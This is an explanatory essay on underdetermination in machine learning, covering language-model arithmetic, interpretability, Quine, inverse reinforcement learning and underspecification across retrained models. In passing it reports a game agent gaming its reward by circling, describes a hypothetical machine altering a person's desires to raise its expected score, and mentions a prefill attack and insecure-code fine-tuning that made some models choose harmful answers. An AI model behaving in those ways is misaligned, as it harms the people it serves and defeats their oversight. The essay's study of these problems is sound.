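In *AI-rithmetic*, a study from Google, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Many errors occurred where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10, just below or just at the threshold for carrying. For several models, these errors looked like independent accidents, as they would if the model followed the right procedure but sometimes slipped. If a model fails at each such column with probability p, its probability of getting a sum with n such columns right is (1 − p)^n. With a 2 percent failure rate and 15 such columns, that would be 74 percent.

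Other errors depended on features that have nothing to do with addition. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits numbers into groups of three digits before they reach the network. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models got 96.8 to 100 percent of problems right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6 to 73.8 percent when the digits merely looked as if they would produce a long run of carries. A model that added column by column with occasional slips should not do worse on the second kind of problem, so these models seem to respond partly to how a problem looks.

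Researchers can also change the conditions while leaving the correct rule the same. When Raju and Netrapalli had a model label each digit with its place value before multiplying, accuracy improved a great deal, which suggests that the model had trouble finding the right digits. Their formula failed completely in only one case, plain addition by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's errors varied erratically with length, but followed the formula's curve once the prompt imposed a single algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been choosing different algorithms for different lengths. If so, its errors came from both noise and switching rules, and classifying them as either slips or signs of a different rule would be wrong.

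### Long addition in the leading models of 2026

Barman and colleagues tested open models of modest size, with at most 70 billion weights, and switched off the Qwen3 models' option of reasoning at length before answering. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what the best systems can do. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand reported in *Sketchpad* a comparison of three models on 220 problems: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All of their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

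That is a large improvement on the models of 2025, most of which made errors at 20 digits in the tests by Bie and colleagues. It is also evidence against any claim that a model can't learn from finite data to add numbers far beyond ordinary lengths. But the result comes from a single-author preprint, with only 20 problems at each length. A model that gets 14 percent of sums wrong at a given length still has a 5 percent chance of getting all 20 right.

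These models probably did the sums without a calculator, since a line of code would rarely get a 300-digit sum wrong. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it did much better than the other models they tested, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. When ordinary software does the addition, a correct sum gives almost no evidence about the rule in the network's weights.

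### When a finite test is enough

Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Model Successor Functions*, propose judging a model by a weighted average of its errors over all difficulty levels beyond those in training, with weights that add up to one. If the weight halves with each extra digit, the first ten lengths beyond training carry 99.9 percent of the total. Researchers can estimate this average from a finite test, but only because they chose to give longer numbers almost no weight.

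Mohsenvand shows that one kind of system allows a stronger conclusion. In his Sketchpad, a small language model adds two numbers one column at a time. At each step an ordinary program gives it two digits and a carry, and it returns the digit of the answer and the next carry. Nothing else passes from one step to the next. Each digit cell can hold one of ten digits or be blank, and the carry is present or absent, so the model has only 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs. Mohsenvand trained and checked it on all 242, and proved that a model that passes this check adds numbers of any length correctly, provided the surrounding program works as it should. He has not formally verified that program.

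The examples leave nothing undetermined here, because they cover every input the model will meet. This holds only if the model cannot read its earlier steps. Mohsenvand also proves that if it can, as language models can when they write out their working, no finite set of tests guarantees that it will stay correct.

His proof constructs a network much like quus for a simple task with two possible states. One extra component pushes toward the wrong answer with a strength of 4Rk/(3M + 5 + n), where R is the lead of the right answer, M is the length of the longest test, n is the number of tokens so far, and k is how many of those tokens are of a certain kind. If M is 100 and all tokens are of that kind, the push reaches 400/405 of R after 100 tokens, too little to change the answer. After 102 tokens it reaches 408/407 of R, and the network gets the answer wrong. The proof shows that such networks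 exist, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

### Looking inside the network

If tests can't settle how a model will behave on longer inputs, its weights might. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* use a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what computation it performs. Many of their explanations take the form of a *circuit*, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a graph of components and the causal links between them.

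Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who worked mainly with Meta's Llama models, found that the models add using a "bag of heuristics". Many groups of neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely, and the model gives the correct sum because enough groups make it more likely. No single group carries out a general method. Other researchers have found that models represent a number partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suits numbers written in base ten.

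Each remainder works like a position on a dial. On a dial with 100 marks, starting at 68 and turning 57 more marks ends at 25. If a rough estimate puts the sum near 120, the answer must be 125 rather than 25 or 225. A network can store a position as a sine and a cosine, and combine two positions with the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described models as adding in this way.

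Findings like these can support predictions about untested inputs. If a model relied only on a 100-mark dial and a rough estimate of size, it should fail once its estimates are off by more than 50. But this work mostly concerns answers that a model produces in one step. A model that writes out a 300-digit sum column by column relies on many such steps and must find the right digits each time.

Barman and colleagues also found that a model can have useful internal structure and still fail to add longer numbers. They tried to read the last digit of the sum from the internal activity of Llama-3.2-1B. After ordinary fine-tuning, they succeeded 12.7 percent of the time, barely better than the 10 percent expected by chance. With the added code for each number's value, they succeeded 84.8 percent of the time, but that version still got only 0.1 percent of sums right when the numbers had three or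 four more digits than in training.

Interpretability research has its own underdetermination problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that computed simple yes/no functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. In every case, several circuits reproduced the network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal test of whether the network's internal states change as the algorithm predicts.

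A network that reports whether exactly one of A and B is true might compute "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A". These descriptions give the same output for all four possible inputs, so someone who cares only about the outputs needn't choose between them. In a large network, two explanations that fit every test so far might give different predictions for new inputs, so choosing between them is like choosing among the four mail filters. Researchers can narrow the choice by finding an input or an intervention for which the predictions differ, but they can't list all the candidates as they can for a tiny network.

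Even a unique and complete explanation of how a network works would not answer Kripke's skeptic, who could accept everything an engineer says about its weights. Suppose she finds a component that loses the carry whenever a number has more than 40 digits. She can then predict what the network will do with 41-digit numbers without running it, so she has evidence about its dispositions. But as with the slipping gears in Kripke's example, the lost carry counts as a fault only because she wanted the network to add.

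## Quine's underdetermination and the inference of goals from behavior

Quine asked whether a linguist who knew all of a speaker's dispositions to use words could work out what the words mean, and concluded that several equally good answers would remain. Some AI researchers propose putting a machine in a similar position, where it would watch how people behave and infer what they want, so that nobody has to write the objective down.

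### Rivals for a scientific theory

Philosophers use "underdetermination" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that finite data fit more than one hypothesis, as with the emeralds and the mail filter. In those cases, examining the right emerald or labeling the right message would decide between the hypotheses.

Quine's thesis about theories was stronger. He held that two different theories could fit all *possible* observations, including those that nobody will ever make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no experiment could show which is right.

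Quine himself had doubts about the general thesis. Spelling "electron" differently throughout a theory gives a different set of sentences with the same observable consequences, but this kind of rival is uninteresting. An interesting rival would have to be one that nobody could turn into the original by reinterpreting its words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he called it an "open question" whether a complete theory of the world would have such rivals.

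Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers had overstated the importance of such rivals. New instruments change what people can observe. A theory yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, for instance about how a telescope works, and scientists revise those assumptions. So two theories that agree on all observations today may later disagree. Laudan and Leplin added that evidence can favor one of two theories even if they have exactly the same observable consequences. If a broader theory implies only one of them, findings that support the broader theory indirectly support that one.

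Defenders of underdetermination reply that one should compare whole systems of belief, which already include the assumptions about telescopes. They add that a theory can always have some rival without always having the same one. *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination* (2000) criticizes a later version of the argument, in which Leplin relies on independently confirmed assumptions. It argues that he is inconsistent in allowing only assumptions that fit theories scientists have already confirmed.

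Laudan and Leplin show that we can't simply assume that a theory has permanent rivals. Many philosophers go further and say that scientists can keep believing a theory until someone produces a serious alternative. Asking for a serious alternative is reasonable, but in machine learning one is often easy to produce, as the four rules for sorting mail show.

### Gavagai

Quine's other thesis concerns translation. A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests this by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when she points at a rabbit and disagrees when she points at an owl, so she writes down "rabbit". A second linguist, who suspects that the speaker's people think of the world as made up of parts, writes down "undetached rabbit part". Every test that supports her translation also supports his, because a rabbit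 is never present without its parts.

A linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes wouldn't establish that "gavagai" means the whole rabbit, because the linguist also had to translate the word for "same". If that word means "part of the same rabbit as", yes is the right answer for rabbit parts too. Quine thought a translator could always make such adjustments. The translator could even take every name to refer to the whole universe minus the thing named, if he reinterpreted every other word to match. "Fido is a dog" would then mean that the universe minus Fido is the universe minus a dog, which is true exactly when Fido is a dog.

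In these examples the two manuals disagree about what the words refer to but agree about when a sentence is true. Quine also believed that two manuals could fit all of a speaker's dispositions and still disagree about whole sentences, so that one translates a remark as something true and the other as something false. He thought he had a "trivial proof" of the claim about reference, but in late work he called the claim about whole sentences a "conjecture".

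Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is only ordinary underdetermination. Physicists also have rival theories that fit their evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that choosing a theory of physics settles what we take the physical facts to be but still leaves translation open. Two linguists who agree about every particle and every disposition can still use different translation manuals. Since Quine thought the physical facts determine all the facts, he concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right.

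The argument also depends on the claim that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about behavior in observable circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this behaviorism as the form that Quine's reliance on physical facts took when he considered translation. Someone who thinks that what happens in a speaker's brain also helps determine what she means can accept everything Quine says about the tests and still believe that one manual is right. Critics also point out that his conclusion applies to the linguists' own language, so there would be no settled facts about what the linguists themselves mean.

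Quine accepted that people translate successfully. He thought that a linguist should choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier and treats the speaker as someone who sees the world much as the linguist does. The second reason relies on what philosophers call the principle of charity, an assumption that the linguist brings to the evidence.

### Learning a goal from what someone does

In *reinforcement learning*, a machine tries actions and receives scores from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Writing a good reward function is difficult. In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race.

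Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A *policy* specifies what someone does in every situation. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine starts with a policy and a description of where each action leads, and looks for a reward function that the policy maximizes. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that act successfully. A reward is often a much shorter description than a policy, and it can be useful in new places. For example, a machine that has learned that a taxi driver in Leeds wants short trips without tolls can plan a route in Bristol, which it couldn't do if it had only copied his turns in Leeds.

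Ng and Russell also noticed that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior, because if every action earns nothing, whatever the driver does is optimal. They therefore added an inductive bias, preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a later method, which assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If the reward were zero, the driver would pick every turn equally often, and a day of watching him would show that he doesn't.

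### A person who keeps eating cake

These methods assume that the machine knows roughly how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if it doesn't. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits someone's policy π if p(R) = π.

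They also assume that the machine already has the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. More observation would therefore add no information, and the machine is in the same position as Quine's linguist with the complete list of dispositions.

Suppose Ruth eats cake every evening when her husband has left some in the kitchen, but walks past the cake counter when she shops. The table shows five ways to split this behavior into a planner and a reward.

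| Planner | Reward | What a machine would do to maximize this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes whichever action has the highest reward | 1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | Leave everything as it is |
| Takes whichever action has the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | Stop her eating cake at home and make her buy it at the shop |
| Does what Ruth does, regardless of the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |
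| Plans sensibly, but gives in to food in front of her | Health counts for more than the taste of cake | Ask her husband to keep cake out of the kitchen |
| Reverses the reward, then plans sensibly but gives in to food in front of her | Good health and the taste of cake both count as bad | Damage her health |

All five fit everything Ruth does. According to the first, she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she gets, and according to the second, she does the worst thing every time. Most people who know her would choose the fourth.

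The third row shows that behavior alone rules out no reward. A planner that ignores its reward can produce Ruth's policy from any reward function, so the zeros in that row could be replaced with a reward for collecting stamps and the pair would still fit. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how bad this could be for a machine designed to help. The machine's *regret* is the gap between the result it gets and the best result it could have got. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward consistent with all its information about Ruth.

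Uncertainty about the reward can also give the machine a reason to change Ruth. Suppose the best life it can arrange for her scores 10 by her present reward. It could instead make her crave something easy to supply, such as watching a flashing light. Her life would then score 100 by the new craving and 9.5 by her old reward. If the machine assigns even a 1 percent probability to the craving being what she really wants, changing her has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is higher than the 10 from leaving her as she is.

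### Why short descriptions don't pick the sensible split

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for short descriptions favors the splits in the second and third rows, although they look contrived. They measure the length of each split by its Kolmogorov complexity, as Solomonoff did for hypotheses.

Suppose the shortest program for all of Ruth's behavior is a million bits long. Any program for a planner and a reward that fit her becomes a program for her behavior if we add the instruction "apply this planner to this reward". If that instruction takes 50 bits, no split into planner and reward can be shorter than 999,950 bits. A programmer can also build each of the first three rows from the program for Ruth's behavior by adding a short wrapper, such as "ignore the reward and do this". If the wrapper also takes 50 bits, these splits are at most 1,000,050 bits long, so they are within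 100 bits of the shortest possible split.

The sensible split is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each of Ruth's choices falls short of what she wants. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A program for their behavior has to include the offers, but a sensible split also has to include how much of each offer was a mistake, and people judge that differently. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and that some people changed their minds about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. A particular split therefore contains information about the person judging Ruth as well as about Ruth. If this information takes 1,000 extra bits, the sensible split has almost no probability under Solomonoff's prior.

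Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose Ruth's brain did contain a goal and a separate procedure for pursuing it, and the shortest program for her behavior stated both and applied the procedure to the goal. That split would then be the shortest, and the first three rows would be up to 100 bits longer, because they contain the whole program for her behavior plus a wrapper. Armstrong and Mindermann treat such small differences as ties, but under Solomonoff's prior 100 bits would be decisive. Human brains probably don't divide so neatly, though, and if they did, the division might not match what Ruth's friends would call her goals and her mistakes.

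Some people have suggested other measures. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward, since it runs about as fast as the behavior itself. Looking only for the simplest reward favors a reward of zero everywhere, and looking only for the simplest planner favors the one that takes the highest reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the first three rows, but it allows mixtures, such as one that uses the first row on weekdays and the third at weekends.

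### Adding assumptions

One reply is to assume that people are rational, as economists do when they infer what people prefer from what they buy. Under this assumption, the machine selects the first row and infers that Ruth wants the cake. Ziebart's version allows for occasional mistakes, but not for the same mistake every evening. If she eats the cake on 19 evenings out of 20, it infers that the value of eating exceeds the value of leaving it by ln 19, or about 2.9. The more often she gives in to temptation, the larger this inferred difference becomes.

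Owain Evans and colleagues instead wrote specific human biases into the model, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. This could explain why Ruth resists cake in the shop and eats it at home. But her behavior would also make sense if she loved eating cake and hated buying it. The model yields temptation as the explanation only because its designers assumed, probably rightly, that such odd preferences are unlikely.

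Watching people in more environments helps if they choose optimally. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that a machine could then recover a person's reward, apart from its scale and a constant, by watching the person in every environment that the actions could create. But if Ruth's rationality is unknown, each new environment only adds to the list of what she does. If she eats cake at a wedding, a reward for eating cake at weddings can be added to the first row.

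The machine could also ask Ruth, who says that she wishes she ate less. But talking is behavior too, and a planner that maximizes reward will say this if saying it has a reward of 1. The linguists had the same trouble when they asked whether one gavagai was the same as another. People's answers about their own values can also change with the order of the questions, and people are often unaware of their own biases.

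But the engineer can decide to believe what Ruth says when she is calm and has thought about it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. These assumptions concern which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and no observation can establish them. The two point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Their result therefore doesn't rule out machines learning what people want. A machine with a few good assumptions might infer the rest from behavior, much as a charitable linguist does. Somebody has to supply the assumptions, but that may be far easier than writing down a whole objective.

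Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), assume instead that the person knows the machine is learning from her and wants it to succeed. They prove that acting as she would if she were alone is then no longer the best policy, because she can teach. Ruth might walk the long way around the kitchen to show the machine where the plates are. Unless the machine treats this as a lesson, it will infer that she prefers the longer route.

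The process that produces a person's behavior is another kind of evidence about their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with a hand that is very likely to beat Bob's, but Bob is betting as if he has the only hand that beats hers. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and trust his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites. Reading the program that Alice runs might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But that works only if the parts of the program labeled "cards" and "Bob" stand for what they seem to stand for, and a real brain has no such labels. Chomsky's reply to Quine suggests that if facts about the brain help to determine what Alice wants, a better understanding of brains could settle the question even though her behavior can't.

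### What behavior can determine if people choose well

Most recent work on inverse reinforcement learning keeps the assumption that people choose well apart from random noise, and asks how much of the reward their behavior then determines. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that produce a policy. In the version for a reward that doesn't change over time, it is

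r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that comes next, E is the average over the possible next situations, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. ν can be any function, and each choice gives another reward that fits. If ν is zero, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this reward always fits. This reward closely resembles the first row of Ruth's table, where she is rewarded for doing what she does.

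The choice of ν can matter a great deal. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Ruth gets a reward of 3 for eating cake and nothing for anything else. She will then eat it on about 95 percent of evenings. Suppose instead that she gets nothing for eating, but a reward of 3.33 for being full afterwards. This is worth 0.9 × 3.33, or 3, at the moment of choice, so she will eat the cake just as often. The second reward comes from the first by setting ν to 3.33 when she is full and to 0 otherwise. If someone invents a cake that isn't filling, the first reward implies she will still eat it on 95 percent of evenings, and the second implies only half.

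*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of data from the original environment can distinguish between such rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous ranges of situations and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value in situations the person never reaches.

Researchers have several ways to narrow the choice. They can watch Ruth with the new cake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if actions lead to sufficiently different results in different environments, a reward learned from those environments will transfer to a new one, even if the data don't determine it completely. Researchers can also assume that people care only about their situations, not their actions. This excludes the reward for eating, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL,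 Part II* gives a condition on the environment under which the assumption determines the reward up to a constant. Other researchers assume that the true reward has a simple structure, or adopt a convention that picks one reward from each group that fits. A convention is fine for predicting behavior in the same environment, but it gives no reason to expect that the chosen reward will correctly predict what Ruth does with the new cake.

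Another option is to look for a reward that is good enough to predict behavior, even if it isn't the true one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's strategy and whose reward is a weighted sum of d known quantities. If she has fewer than d + 1 actions, her response to a single strategy is not enough to recover all the weights. The paper therefore looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses as the true one.

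All of these results assume that the researcher has described the person's circumstances correctly. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that the learned reward may absorb whatever a model leaves out. A commuter who takes the bus because she has no car will look like someone who enjoys buses. If Ruth's husband had left nothing else to eat in the kitchen, and the machine had no record of that, it would infer that she loves cake.

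## Models that score alike and behave differently

A researcher who infers a person's reward can sometimes write down a formula that describes every reward that fits. An engineer who trains a large network gets one function, without a list of the others that would have fit her examples equally well. She can get some idea of them by retraining the network from different random starting weights, as Mingard and colleagues did, or with the examples in a different order, while keeping her deliberate choices the same.

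Engineers usually judge a model on *held-out data*, which are examples from the same source as the training data that they set aside for testing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently in use. The procedure includes the network's design and the method of adjusting its weights, so an underspecified procedure leaves many models possible even after both the examples and the inductive bias have narrowed the choice.

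D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infectious person stays infectious for D days on average and, early on, infects β others per day. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infectious people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and early case counts reveal only this rate. If it is 0.2, the counts fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. The first pair implies that about 30 percent of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second about 4.5 percent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by computer, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the computer started its search. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

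### Fifty image classifiers and a hundred sentence scorers

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, 50 times. They changed only the *random seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The models averaged 75.9 percent correct on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated copies of those photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Models with nearly the same score on ordinary photographs could therefore differ by several points on pixelated ones, and their ordinary scores were of little use in predicting which would do better.

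Only the spread among the models is evidence of underspecification here. The fall from 76 to 20 percent happened with every seed, so it has some other cause that all 50 models share.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favor the wrong rule. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a growth they think is cancerous. A model trained on photographs of such growths will get its best held-out score by using the ink, so retraining it won't help. In an underspecified case, a model that behaves as the engineer wants can have the same held-out score as one that doesn't. She could choose the model she wants without lowering the score, but she can't tell from the score which one it is.

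Their second case uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They pretrained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched people's ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated sentences about professions, such as "a doctor is walking", as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". The correlation between these results and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. More accurate models had only slightly stronger gender associations, so a model didn't need strong ones to do the task well.

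### A hundred retrainings of one language model

The variation was much wider in an earlier experiment. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

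Each of the 100 models answered between 83.6 and 84.8 percent of the 9,815 held-out questions correctly. On average, two models chosen at random gave the same answer to 93 percent of the questions. There were 6,526 questions that all the models answered correctly and 526 that all of them answered incorrectly.

In the fine-tuning examples, when the second sentence reused words from the first, the first usually implied it. So a model could do well by comparing words, without working out who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues tested the models on sentence pairs for which these two methods give different answers. In each pair below, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first doesn't imply the second.

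| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five kinds of pair in this category | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

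Guessing at random would get 50 percent. When the first sentence did imply the second, the models were right at least 93 percent of the time. A model that compares words would also do well on these cases.

None of the 100 models reliably used the meaning of these sentences. The best got 55 percent, and the worst almost always labeled the second sentence as following from the first. The seed affected how strongly a model relied on the shortcut, but all 100 models failed on the passive sentences in the third row, so something they had in common caused that failure.

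McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many sets of weights with equally low error, and that small chance differences determine which one a network reaches. They propose giving networks stronger inductive biases or training them on a wider range of sentences. They add that children hear very different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars.

Better pretraining reduced the problem without any new fine-tuning examples. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports scores on the full test, where a model that only compares words gets 50 percent. BERT-large averaged 72 to 78 percent, depending on the training software. RoBERTa-large, which has about as many weights but which Facebook pretrained on far more text, averaged 80 to 82 percent. A model that scores 82 percent and gets every pair right where the shortcut works still gets about a third of the other pairs wrong.

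### A model that changes rules during pretraining

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues reported that models often do not gradually replace shallow rules with better ones during pretraining, although these results might suggest that they do. They studied two families of models whose developers have published *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at intervals during pretraining.

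In one test, a prompt contains worked arithmetic problems whose answers count upward: 8 − 7 is 1, 1 + 1 is 2, 192 − 189 is 3. The last problem, left unanswered, is 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction answers 8, and one that continues the count answers 4. Both rules fit every example in the prompt. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers.

OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, favored the correct answer in 81 percent of cases after pretraining on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That fell to 0 percent after 2.19 trillion tokens and rose to 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. The model's scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining, so an engineer watching only those scores would have missed these changes.

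Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping" and tested several ordinary explanations for it. One more training step hardly changed the probabilities, even with an unusually large weight update, so the model wasn't jumping back and forth at every step. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints made the swings smaller but didn't remove them. The swings also appeared when the researchers measured the gap between the two probabilities instead of only checking which was larger.

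A checkpoint that applied the general rule in one test often didn't in another. On two sets of film reviews with deliberately reversed labels, for example, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43. So we can't say that a checkpoint as a whole is in a "good" or "bad" mode. Larger models applied the general rule more often and more consistently across tests, but they still switched on harder tasks.

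The choice of checkpoint also affected the results of later training. The researchers gave the same mathematics training to a checkpoint that had done well on their tests and to a later one that had done badly. The first then scored 36.3 percent on a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8 percent. After identical general training, the first scored 53 percent and the second 21 percent on resisting an attack in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. In another experiment, fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

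The researchers think general and shallow rules compete for limited room in the network, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining affects which wins. In a small test, they continued pretraining from one OLMo3-32B checkpoint with three different selections of text. With randomly chosen text, the model kept switching between doing the arithmetic and adding one. With text that had favored the arithmetic in the original run, it kept doing the arithmetic, and with text that had favored the pattern, it kept following the pattern.

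This is good evidence that selecting pretraining text can stabilize a model's choice between two rules that fit the same prompt. But the researchers used only one checkpoint and selected the text by its effect on the task they then measured. The experiment doesn't show that such text would stabilize other behavior, or that anyone could identify it without first observing a full training run.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether simplicity could identify the better checkpoints, using several measures, including the complexity of each network's internal activity. The measures had average correlations of 0.35 to 0.56 with performance, but only after the researchers had picked the best layer of the network for each one, and a random measure reached 0.4 when they picked its best layer too. Some checkpoints that applied the general rule had simple internal activity and others had complex activity,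 so an engineer can't yet use such a measure to choose a checkpoint. The result doesn't conflict with what Mingard and colleagues found about simple functions, because these are not measures of description length.

### Finding the second rule and asking someone

If two rules fit the examples, the engineer could try to find both before she uses the model and then say which one she meant. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, proposes this and illustrates it with an old story about a network that had supposedly learned to detect tanks. In the story, all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. A person looking at the same photographs might have asked whether the engineer meant tanks or sunshine.

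The article stresses that a system needs to notice when another *kind* of rule fits its examples, which is different from asking about borderline cases. A system that has learned to identify tanks by brightness might show its user random patterns of medium brightness. She would say that none are tanks, and the system would conclude that tanks are very bright. One suggestion is to block the learned rule and see whether the system can learn a different one from the same examples.

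One commenter on the article thought a fairly capable system could predict what people would say about each possible reading, so the hard part would be getting it to ask. Another replied that designers can't rely on that ability while the system is still learning what a "user" is.

The company Aligned AI tried its algorithm, ACE, on a case much like the tanks. Its labeled pictures showed smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. Bar color is much easier for a network to learn than expression, but the company reported that ACE found both rules. Let's call the label for the smiling faces "yes" and the label for the frowning faces "no". No labeled picture showed a smile with a blue bar or a frown with a red bar, so four rules fit, as in the mail example.

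| Rule | Smiling face, blue bar | Frowning face, red bar |
|---|---|---|
| Yes if the face smiles | yes | no |
| Yes if the bar is red | no | yes |
| Yes if the face smiles and the bar is red | no | no |
| Yes if the face smiles or the bar is red | yes | yes |

ACE is proprietary, so it isn't clear how it found the first two rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method that anyone can use. It trains a network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which has to label the training examples correctly. It also trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabeled pictures of the kind the network will be used on, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict another's.

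Suppose the unlabeled pictures contain all four combinations of expression and bar color in equal numbers. The rule about smiles gives yes for half of the pictures, the rule about red bars gives yes for half, and both give yes for a quarter. These two rules are independent, since ½ × ½ = ¼. No other pair of rules in the table is independent. For example, "smiles and red" gives yes for a quarter of the pictures and "smiles or red" for three quarters. If these were independent, both would give yes for 3/16 of the pictures, but the actual fraction is 4/16.

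Once the heads differ, a person labels the pictures they disagree about most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. In Lee and colleagues' tests where a misleading feature always accompanied the correct label, four labels were enough for the method to do better than two others that fine-tuned a network on 128. They also point out that chest X-rays of people with a collapsed lung often show the thin tube doctors use to treat it, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who haven't been treated, the ones doctors most need it for.

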